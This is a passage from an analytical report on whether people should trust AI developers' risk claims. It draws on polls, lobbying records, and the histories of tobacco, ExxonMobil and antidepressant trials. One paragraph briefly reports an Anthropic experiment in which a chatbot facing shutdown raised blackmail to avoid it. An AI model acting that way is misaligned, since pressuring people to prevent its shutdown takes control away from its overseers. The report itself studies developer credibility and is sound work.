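| Trustworthy | Credibility | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | Credibility | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | Prudence | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners | Prudence | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
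| Unbiased in their own area | Lack of bias | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Overcome their biases | Lack of bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |

Respondents rated AI scientists only about a quarter of a point below scientists in general on competence, but more than half a point below on trustworthiness. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences. People seem fairly ready to accept that AI scientists are competent, but much less ready to trust their motives or caution. A developer that answers public doubt with more technical detail may therefore be demonstrating competence that people already accept.

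The scores hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had started using AI. Political ideology mattered much less than in the other fields. On the overall scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists.

Walter and colleagues concluded that AI science had not yet become politicised. Pew's 2026 figures suggest that views of AI companies may be becoming politicised. Morning Consult also found that Democrats' average net trust in leading AI brands fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Democrats were more suspicious of the companies in these polls, whereas liberals thought slightly better of the scientists. People apparently distinguish AI scientists from AI companies, but nobody asked these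 respondents which group they thought a developer's research staff belonged to.

### Other countries

Distrust of AI companies looks less widespread outside the United States. In Edelman's survey, 83% of respondents in China trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, almost as many as trusted scientists. Chinese respondents may have been more reluctant to express distrust to a pollster, but Brazilians were also twice as likely as Americans to trust chief executives.

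Morning Consult measured trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries by subtracting the share of people who distrusted it from the share who trusted it. Net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, compared with 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. This measures whether people expect a product's brand to do the right thing, which is different from whether they would believe OpenAI's risk assessments. Still, the differences between countries are a reason not to apply the American polls to a global audience.

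People in many countries also have more faith than Americans in the bodies that could check developers' claims. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an international survey in which only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country covered. The average was 54%, and Singapore reached 81%. An American who doubts a developer is therefore less likely than a Singaporean to have a regulator they trust.

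Lahiri cites surveys in which 84% of Europeans thought AI needed careful management, but more than 60% did not feel informed about the potential risks of using AI in scientific research.

### Policymakers

A developer can influence policymakers by gaining access to put its case to them, by setting the agenda so that they discuss the dangers and remedies it has chosen, or by changing what they believe about AI. Changes in belief are the hardest of these to document, and access is the easiest because lobbyists file reports and legislatures publish testimony.

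Developers have access to policymakers. OpenAI's federal lobbying filings show that its spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. More recently, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes well-funded political action committees, backed by Meta, OpenAI and others, that oppose many restrictions on the industry. These committees accuse AI safety groups of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Advisers may also have undisclosed ties to developers that lobbying filings don't capture.

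Companies with access to policymakers do not always get what they ask for. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful models. The senators were friendly, and one asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Two years later, Congress had not created the agency. The hearing shows that senators thought Altman was worth consulting, but it does not show how much of his account of the danger they believed or whether they would have acted differently without it.

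The evidence on agenda-setting is more direct, though much of it is testimony. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine the management of information that reaches policymakers. Seven thought companies gained influence because officials look up to them, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts worried mostly about absent or weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others.

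Seventeen interviews can show how industry influence might work, but they are too few to establish how often it does. The experts may also have noticed agenda-setting most because it is visible, whereas a change in an official's mind after reading a system card is hard to observe. Many Americans share the experts' suspicion. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that people think AI companies have too much influence on lawmakers. This is evidence of the companies' reputation, but it is weak evidence of how much they influence lawmakers.

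Developers' influence on the policy agenda is easier to show when officials cite a developer or repeat its words, as Ursula von der Leyen did with the 2023 open letter on extinction. A case in California also connects developers' test results to a law. After vetoing Senate Bill 1047, the state's governor asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy. Their June 2025 report cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's publications as evidence that models were becoming more dangerous. Three months later, the governor signed Senate Bill 53, which drew on the report and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

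The California experts treated developers' admissions and assurances differently. They cited admissions as evidence of risk, but recommended outside checks and protection for whistleblowers, which would be unnecessary if a developer's word were enough. The theory of cheap talk suggests that a regulator should listen in roughly this way to a company that wants lighter rules. A developer's publication also influenced policy here without officials trusting developers in general.

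Even this case does not establish that the system cards changed anyone's beliefs. The experts knew a lot about AI before they read the cards, and may have cited them as convenient support for views they already held. The law might also have passed without those citations. To measure a change in belief, a researcher would have to ask officials about a risk before and after they saw a developer's claim, and compare their answers with those of officials who had not seen it.

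Surveys of officials suggest that many would be open to persuasion. In *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Many felt underprepared and poorly informed about AI. Republican officials' support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, but ChatGPT was also released in that period, so the rise could be due to their own experience with it, news coverage or developers' statements.

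### Influence without trust

People often rely on sources they distrust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Pew found that chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while confidence in the companies did not change. Using a chatbot is different from believing a company's risk report, but a legislative aide who distrusts a developer may similarly rely on it when it is the only source of information about an unreleased model.

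People also learn about developers' findings from third parties. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about one of Anthropic's experiments, in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video reached 10 million views. The viewers chose to watch Spartz, and their trust in Anthropic may have made little difference.

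Some of the people who pass on developers' findings want to restrain those developers. At a Berkeley event for people who make online videos, speakers recommended looking for ideas in research papers, including papers from AI companies they hope to see regulated. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content. View counts measure how many people a claim reached, not how many believed it, but a distrusted company's results could persuade people this way. If there is a sleeper effect, the claims may also become more persuasive over time.

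A developer may not need the general public's trust to influence policy. Its influence could depend on a few hundred officials, advisers and journalists, who are too few to have much effect on a national poll. The groups that distrust AI companies most may also have the least contact with these people. In Morning Consult's survey, among people earning at least $100,000, those who trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who did not by 11 points. Among people earning less than $50,000, those who did not trust the companies outnumbered those who did by 22 points.

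Low trust in AI companies can be a sign that people believed a developer. Someone who believes Amodei's warning that AI could be catastrophic has a good reason to tell YouGov that AI companies should not be making the decisions, but someone who thinks the warning is a sales pitch may give the same answer. A pollster could tell them apart by asking about a specific claim, such as whether OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra makes the model sound more dangerous than it is, less dangerous, or about right.

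## What tobacco, oil and drug companies told the public

Polls can show how many people believe AI developers, but judging whether people should believe them requires a record of what the developers knew when they spoke. Nobody outside the companies has a full one. Outsiders have assembled much of the equivalent record for tobacco, oil and drug companies, mostly because litigants, journalists or regulators obtained documents the companies had not published. These industries are notorious partly because they were caught, so their histories can't show how often companies mislead the public. The histories are better evidence of how a company can mislead the public and what outsiders needed to find out.

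### Tobacco companies and the promise of research

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. In January 1954, most of the large American cigarette companies responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful. They also promised to put people's health before every other consideration and to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which a respected scientist would lead.

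The research committee was part of a public relations strategy. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm, persuaded the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it. The companies could use their money to amplify researchers who doubted the link between smoking and disease, which would keep a controversy going.

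A newspaper reader in 1954 could hardly have seen that tobacco companies were funding research to create doubt about whether smoking caused lung cancer, because companies that sincerely wanted to know the truth would also have paid for research. Even a careful study of some other cause of lung cancer would have served this strategy. It would have made a real contribution to medicine, but it would also have made cigarettes look like one of many possible causes.

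The companies' internal papers came out decades later. In 1963, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies behind the Frank Statement, wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. An executive there wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

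*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* explains that two legal settlements in 1998 and a later federal racketeering ruling require tobacco companies to publish internal documents that they hand over in smoking and health cases. The companies still withhold some, claiming legal privilege or trade secrets. The missing documents include drafts of their presentations to a scientific panel that advised the US drug regulator on supposedly less harmful tobacco products. The available documents show scientists, lawyers and executives coordinating closely over what to tell the panel, but they can't establish that this changed the panel's conclusions.

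The size of the archive creates a different problem, because researchers have to choose which documents matter. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, began with search terms such as "nicotine addiction", each of which returned more than 40,000 results. Anyone looking for a damning sentence would probably find one in the papers of any large company, so a single memo is weaker evidence than a comparison that selects documents by a rule.

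When the UK government consulted on whether to make all cigarette packs look alike, it asked for any further evidence on packaging that might help. The tobacco industry had decades of its own research indicating that a pack's design can affect how smokers think a cigarette tastes, wrongly suggest that a brand is less dangerous, and make it more appealing to young people. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* reports that the four big international tobacco companies cited a great deal of other evidence in their submissions but none of this internal research. An official could not have discovered the omission by checking the citations, and it came to light only because lawsuits had already made the companies' files public.

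*Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reached that conclusion.

*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news report, misread an odds ratio of 88 when it described authors with industry ties as 88 times more likely to reach a "not harmful" verdict. The odds of that verdict were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94, which fell to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the quality of the reviews and other differences. Among authors with ties, 94% reached the verdict, compared with 13% of the rest, so those with ties were about seven times as likely to reach it.

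That gap is still enormous, but it does not show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, sponsorship increased the number of reassuring reviews available to readers trying to learn whether passive smoking is harmful. About three quarters of the articles did not disclose how they were funded, so most readers could not have taken the sponsorship into account.

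Passive smoking is probably an extreme case. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) looked at medical reviews more generally in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, and were uncertain whether financial conflicts were associated with the results. They still recommend using reviews without such conflicts where possible and reading the conclusions of the others sceptically.

### ExxonMobil's scientists and its advertisements

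In 2015, journalists published internal documents from the oil company Exxon, whose scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, denied that it had suppressed climate research. It listed more than 50 journal articles by its scientists and invited the public to read the documents and decide.

For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) analysed 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) from *The New York Times*. They recorded whether each document expressed acceptance that global warming is real and caused by people, doubt about this, both, or neither. They counted doubt as reasonable if the document predated the UN climate panel's first report of the relevant conclusion. By this test, doubt about whether the world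 was warming was reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about whether people were responsible was reasonable up to 1995.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted | Only reasonable doubt | Some or only unreasonable doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% | 0% | 34% |
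| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 0% | 88% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. Sixty-four percent of all the advertorials expressed doubt that the problem could be solved at an acceptable cost, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed publications.

The 80% figure for internal papers depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt, which covers most of their contents because nearly all of them date from before 1990. Without that allowance, only 17% of the internal papers that took a position simply accepted human-caused warming, 61% both accepted and doubted it, and 22% only doubted it. In a typical briefing from 1982, Exxon reported no clear evidence that the earth was warming yet, but estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1°C. This was an honest account of the science at the time, but much less certain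 than the popular idea that Exxon privately knew everything would suggest.

The comparison between journal articles and advertorials is more reliable because both types appeared in the same years. It also withstands the objection that Supran and Oreskes treated Exxon and Mobil as one company even before they merged. Mobil contradicted itself before the merger. In 1995, it helped write an industry primer that found the arguments of climate sceptics unconvincing, but in 1997 it told newspaper readers that "we still don't know" what role man-made gases might play. The merged company also contradicted itself. In 2000, it ran an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures in one part of the Atlantic. The scientist who produced the data called this use of it "very misleading". One of the company's own scientists worked on the UN climate panel's 2001 report, which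 attributed most of the recent warming to people.

Supran and Oreskes agree with ExxonMobil that it did not suppress climate science. They argue that it contributed to the science in peer-reviewed publications but cast doubt on it much more publicly in advertorials. Half of the publications had 21 citations or fewer, while the advertorials reached millions of readers and cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars. The company's internal plans from 1988 and 1989 included the aim to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

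Supran and Oreskes are not neutral either, since some of their funding came from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had publicly criticised ExxonMobil. The funding is less of a worry because readers can examine the quotations behind each judgement. One of them coded all the documents, and the other independently checked a random 36 and agreed on the overall position in 89% of them. Vijay Swarup of ExxonMobil published a formal criticism of the study, and Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered it in the same journal.

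In 2023, Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the warming that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had projected between 1977 and 2003 with what later happened, and judged 63% to 83% of the projections accurate. On average, the scientists had expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government models. ExxonMobil replied, as it had to earlier studies, that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

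A forecast's accuracy is only partial evidence of what the company's managers believed, since they may have doubted the forecast in 1985. But it does undermine the company's public argument that climate models were too unreliable to act on, because the company's own scientists were publishing projections from similar models.

### The funding effect in drug research

The tobacco and oil studies each cover one industry's position on one question. Drug companies sponsor thousands of trials, and other bodies pay for similar ones, so researchers can estimate how much sponsorship affects conclusions on average. Researchers call the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor the funding effect.

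The best-known estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

| Outcome | How often in sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
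| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit results favour the product | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Harm results favour the product | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would too. That is a moderate effect, far smaller than the gap between reviews of passive smoking. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers and is compatible with a large effect in either direction. It is the more relevant estimate for AI safety, because a developer's report on dangers is more like a study of harms than a study of benefits.

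Sponsored studies did not look worse by the usual standards. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in the quality of randomisation or patient follow-up, and the sponsored studies had better blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Their more favourable results could be partly due to companies funding trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. But Lundh and colleagues think the pattern reflects a bias that standard quality checks can't detect. For example, a trial that compares a company's drug with a weak rival could pass all of these checks.

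Sponsored studies were also more likely to contain conclusions that their own results did not support. A reader who distrusts a sponsor may therefore have reason to discount a paper's summary more than its results table.

### Trials that disappeared

Some of the bias arises after a trial ends, when somebody decides whether and how to publish it. Measuring this bias requires a list of all the trials, published or not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list because companies must register every trial they intend to use to support a new drug, state in advance how they will analyse it, and then submit the results.

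*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 94% of them apparently positive, while the FDA considered 51% of the full 74 positive.

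The drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the full set of trials. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, so the published record exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the problem came from companies that never submitted their results and how much from journals that rejected them.

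de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs and followed all 105 from the FDA's files to the summaries that busy doctors read.

| What a reader sees | Apparently positive | Not positive | Share positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every trial in the FDA's files | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| Only the published trials, as the FDA judged them | 52 | 25 | 68% |
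| The main result as the articles present it | 62 | 15 | 81% |
| The conclusion in the article's summary | 67 | 10 | 87% |

Ten negative trials appeared positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or promoted a secondary outcome to the main one. Five more appeared positive because the articles' summaries declared the drug effective although the main result was not statistically significant. The articles on six of the remaining ten did not clearly report the failure, for instance because they stressed that the drug had done numerically better than the placebo. Only four of the 77 published trials were plainly reported as showing no benefit over a placebo. Other researchers also cited positive trials about three times as often as negative ones, which made the four even harder to find.

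Most of these articles could pass a careful fact-check. The positive trials were generally real successes, and a summary that stresses a secondary outcome may contain no false sentence. Readers are misled because some trials and outcomes are missing from the record, which they can't discover by reading one article, however carefully. People at each stage could also defend their choices. A company scientist may have thought a failed trial was badly run, and an editor may have found it dull.

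De Vries and colleagues found similar problems in psychotherapy research, where no manufacturer stands to gain, so profit is not the only cause. Of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 remained unpublished, and their results were markedly weaker than those of the published trials. Researchers like to report success, so an AI developer's safety team could produce a lopsided record without being told to by managers.

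Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials that were not positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. Rules requiring companies to register trials publicly in advance came into force between the two periods and probably helped, though four drugs are too few to be sure.

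The problem persists. In November 2026, the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy argued in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a leading psychiatric journal had presented a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity as a clear success although the FDA had judged it negative. Kennedy reports spending more than 200 hours on FDA files, trial documents and legal filings for this argument.

### Study 329

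Study 329 shows how hard it can be to correct the record on a drug trial even after the data come out. In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in a trial of 275 depressed adolescents aged 12 to 18. Each patient received paroxetine, a placebo or an older drug. In 2001, a psychiatric journal published an article that described paroxetine as safe and effective for this age group.

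*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original plan. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. That 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the company's plan had set four points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Paroxetine did no better than the placebo on any of the outcomes named in the plan. The 2001 article reported significant benefits on four outcomes, none of which was in the plan.

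The efficacy figures in the reanalysis matched those in the company's own final report on the trial. The company therefore already had the right numbers, and the article differed in which ones it emphasised.

The harms were harder to establish. GSK had used a coding system that could classify suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. Le Noury and colleagues went back to the investigators' original wording and found a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour with paroxetine. GSK gave them about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only through a remote computer system so slow that they could examine the records of just 93 patients. At least 1,000 of the pages were missing. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that doubts about the published article had brought some of them together, which is one reason they made their data available for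 others to check.

Internal documents suggest why the article was written the way it was. The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015) quotes a 1998 company document that set the goal of managing how the data were released "to minimize any potential negative impact". In February 2001, five months before the article appeared, staff wrote that they had planned a large media campaign until they saw the results. Two other company trials had also failed to show that Paxil helped depressed adolescents.

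GSK told the reanalysis team that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of the researchers named as its authors, and denied that it was false or misleading. Le Noury and colleagues describe the article as largely ghostwritten. In 2012, GSK had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wide range of charges, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), the charges included an allegation that the company helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article.

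The journal did not attach a warning to the article until 2025, after a lawyer sued to force its retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, when the journal was still investigating. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that other researchers had cited the article 451 times before the warning, some approvingly.

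### How AI developers compare

AI developers resemble each of these industries in some ways, but no single one is a close match.

| Feature | Tobacco | Oil | Drugs | AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the important data | Companies held research on nicotine and marketing, but anyone could study smokers' health | Mostly public institutions, and the company's forecasts resembled theirs | The company, plus the regulator for trials that support an approval | The developer, with limited access for some outside testers |
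| Which way the public message leaned | Towards reassurance | Towards doubt about the danger in advertisements, close to mainstream science in journals | Towards benefit | Both ways, with warnings about AI and assurances about particular models |
| Whether outsiders can repeat the work | Yes, for effects on health | Yes | Seldom, because trials are expensive, though they can reanalyse data that companies release | Partly for released models, and not for internal ones without permission |
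| Whether outsiders can compare internal and public statements | Yes, in a vast archive that courts opened | In part, from a small set of documents | In part, through regulators' files and lawsuits | Hardly at all |

Of the three industries, the drug industry produces evidence in the way most like AI developers, because both design and run tests of their own products and write the reports. One large difference is that the FDA has a list of drug trials with the planned analyses written down beforehand, while no outside body has a complete register of this kind for the safety tests that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has run. Nobody can therefore calculate how the published results differ from all the results, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. The published system cards might look much the same whether they left out none of the alarming tests or half of them.

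No one has measured the size of the funding effect in AI safety. The figure of 1.27 from medicine should not be used in its place, because it depends on having many similar studies with and without company money, and few bodies outside the developers can run comparable tests on the most capable models. A drug company plainly wants its drug to work, but there is no such agreement on which safety results suit an AI developer. Researchers who study industry ties in computing can show who pays whom, but they have the same difficulty deciding whether a finding is favourable.

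Outsiders depend more on AI developers for evidence than they did on oil companies. Government and university scientists could measure carbon dioxide and build climate models without Exxon's help, so they had grounds to dispute its advertisements as soon as the advertisements appeared. Epidemiologists could likewise count deaths among smokers without a cigarette company's help. Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, but outsiders need the developer's consent to study one that runs only inside the company.

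A late correction is less useful for an AI model than for a drug. The reanalysis of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the original article, but it was useful because doctors were still prescribing paroxetine. AI developers replace their models within months, so a correction that took even two years would concern a model that few people still used. It could still help readers judge whether to trust the developer's next report.

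Developers differ most from the three industries in what they tell the public about danger. Tobacco companies did not advertise the dangers of cigarettes, and warnings appeared on packs because the law required them. Several AI developers volunteer warnings, as OpenAI did with its "Critical" rating for Astra. Critics suspect that these warnings are marketing. Anyone who assumes, based on the tobacco case, that the truth must be worse than whatever a company admits cannot allow for that possibility.

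The older pattern could still hold for part of what developers publish. Their most dramatic warnings often concern future systems or AI in general, while their statements about the models they currently run tend to be calmer. Anthropic, for example, rates the risk from misalignment in its own models as "low". These calmer statements are closer to what the three industries told the public, because they help a company keep using and selling its existing product. They may be true, and METR, for instance, agreed with Anthropic about its July models. But the three industries' history of reassuring the public is more relevant to a developer's claim that its current models are low-risk than to its warnings about the next decade.

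AI developers' internal documents could help settle which suspicion is right. Documents showing less concern than the public warnings would suggest exaggeration, while those showing more would suggest that the developers understated the risk in public, as the tobacco companies did. No developer's archive is open to the public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has put some of the company's early emails on the public record, but these mostly concern who should control and fund it. The courts opened the tobacco companies' files about four decades after the Frank Statement.

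Outsiders can already check whether an AI developer describes the same danger differently to different audiences. Supran and Oreskes' most reliable comparison, between ExxonMobil's journal articles and its advertisements, used only documents that the company had published. The same method would work on a developer's system cards, testimony and advertisements. Researchers could take one danger, such as a model that evades human control, and record how real, serious and manageable each document makes it seem. They would need to compare documents from the same months, because the models change so quickly, and to note how many people each one reached. This would make it easy to spot a developer that is frank in a 200-page report and vague on television, even if every sentence in both were true.

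## What developers publish, what they omit and which ties go undisclosed

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) compared what OpenAI wrote for the general public with what it wrote for researchers, using 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 research publications dating from December 2015 to July 2025. The study used software to count the words belonging to 75 concepts, such as safety, risk and alignment, and the researchers went through the documents that used the word "ethics" or a variant of it. That word appeared in 17.2% of the research publications but only 3.8% of the web articles.

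The 16 OpenAI web articles that used the word "ethics" contained little discussion of the subject. Eleven used the word only once, and the article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it. In 2024, OpenAI's web articles used "ethics" and its variants seven times, "risk" 386 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Two of the three publications that used "ethics" most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, and all three date from 2018 to 2020.

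Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", using ethical language to protect its reputation, but word counts are weak evidence for that. An article about biased medical advice would count as zero if it never used the word "ethics", and "policy" appears 143 times in 2017 mainly because engineers use it for the rule a program follows to choose its next action. Safety and risk also dominated both sets of documents, so nothing in the counts suggests that OpenAI warned one audience while reassuring the other. Testing that would require a comparison of the documents' claims, like the one Supran and Oreskes made.

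### Topics that company research leaves out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines which dangers companies study. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 by people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or six leading American universities. They used an AI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts, and to sort these into eight categories. They also searched for keywords linked to risks that arise once a system is in use, such as misinformation, addictive design, medical use and copyright.

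Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with these risks. When credit for papers with authors from several institutions is divided among those institutions, the companies published about eight papers on misinformation and the universities 53. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, but misinformation still made up roughly three times as large a share of their work as of the companies'. The companies concentrated on testing models before release and on training them to behave as intended.

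These figures give some support to Kayser-Bril's charge that developers' talk of catastrophe crowds out discussion of present harms. But the gap between 4% and 6% is small, and universities, which don't sell chatbots, neglected the same subjects. Universities may lack the data, since only the companies can see how people use their products. The percentages also look low partly because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety. Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety than universities did (16% versus 12%).

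Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards. If a developer tested how well each of its models persuades people but published the results only in system cards, it would look in their study as if it had never researched the subject.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examines which risks seven American and Chinese developers discussed in their system cards and technical reports between 2022 and 2025. The developers regularly discussed discrimination, harmful content and malicious use. They discussed addiction to chatbots and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI, much less often. Academic researchers also paid these subjects little attention, and only about 10 of 18,000 papers at the leading AI conferences of 2025 concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted any discussion of a risk as considering it, so a developer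 could be credited with considering a risk it had never tested for.

### Results without details

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much detail developers give. They collected 186 reports released with models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Annotators scored from 0 to 3 how each document reported on seven social impacts. A document got 0 for not mentioning a test, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

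The release reports of four large developers had these average scores:

| Social impact | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Energy use and emissions | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
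| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial cost | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| All seven | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

The gap between developers and outsiders is probably smaller than the difference between their scores, 0.77 and 2.64. A release report scored zero on every subject it skipped, whereas most third-party studies were included because they came up in a search for the subject being scored. The study also left out dangers such as biological weapons, which developers' safety teams spend much of their time on, so Anthropic's score of 0.51 covers only part of its safety reporting.

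The changes over time are harder to dismiss, because the comparison is with developers' own earlier reporting. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reporting on environmental costs fell across the industry after the third quarter of 2023.

A developer can also publish a precise score and still leave outsiders unable to check it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published results in one database, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length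 of an answer.

In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. Because outsiders also left out most settings, this looks more like poor reporting across the field than a way for developers to hide things. Contributors to the database may also have missed some settings that were reported, for example by copying a score from a system card and overlooking a footnote.

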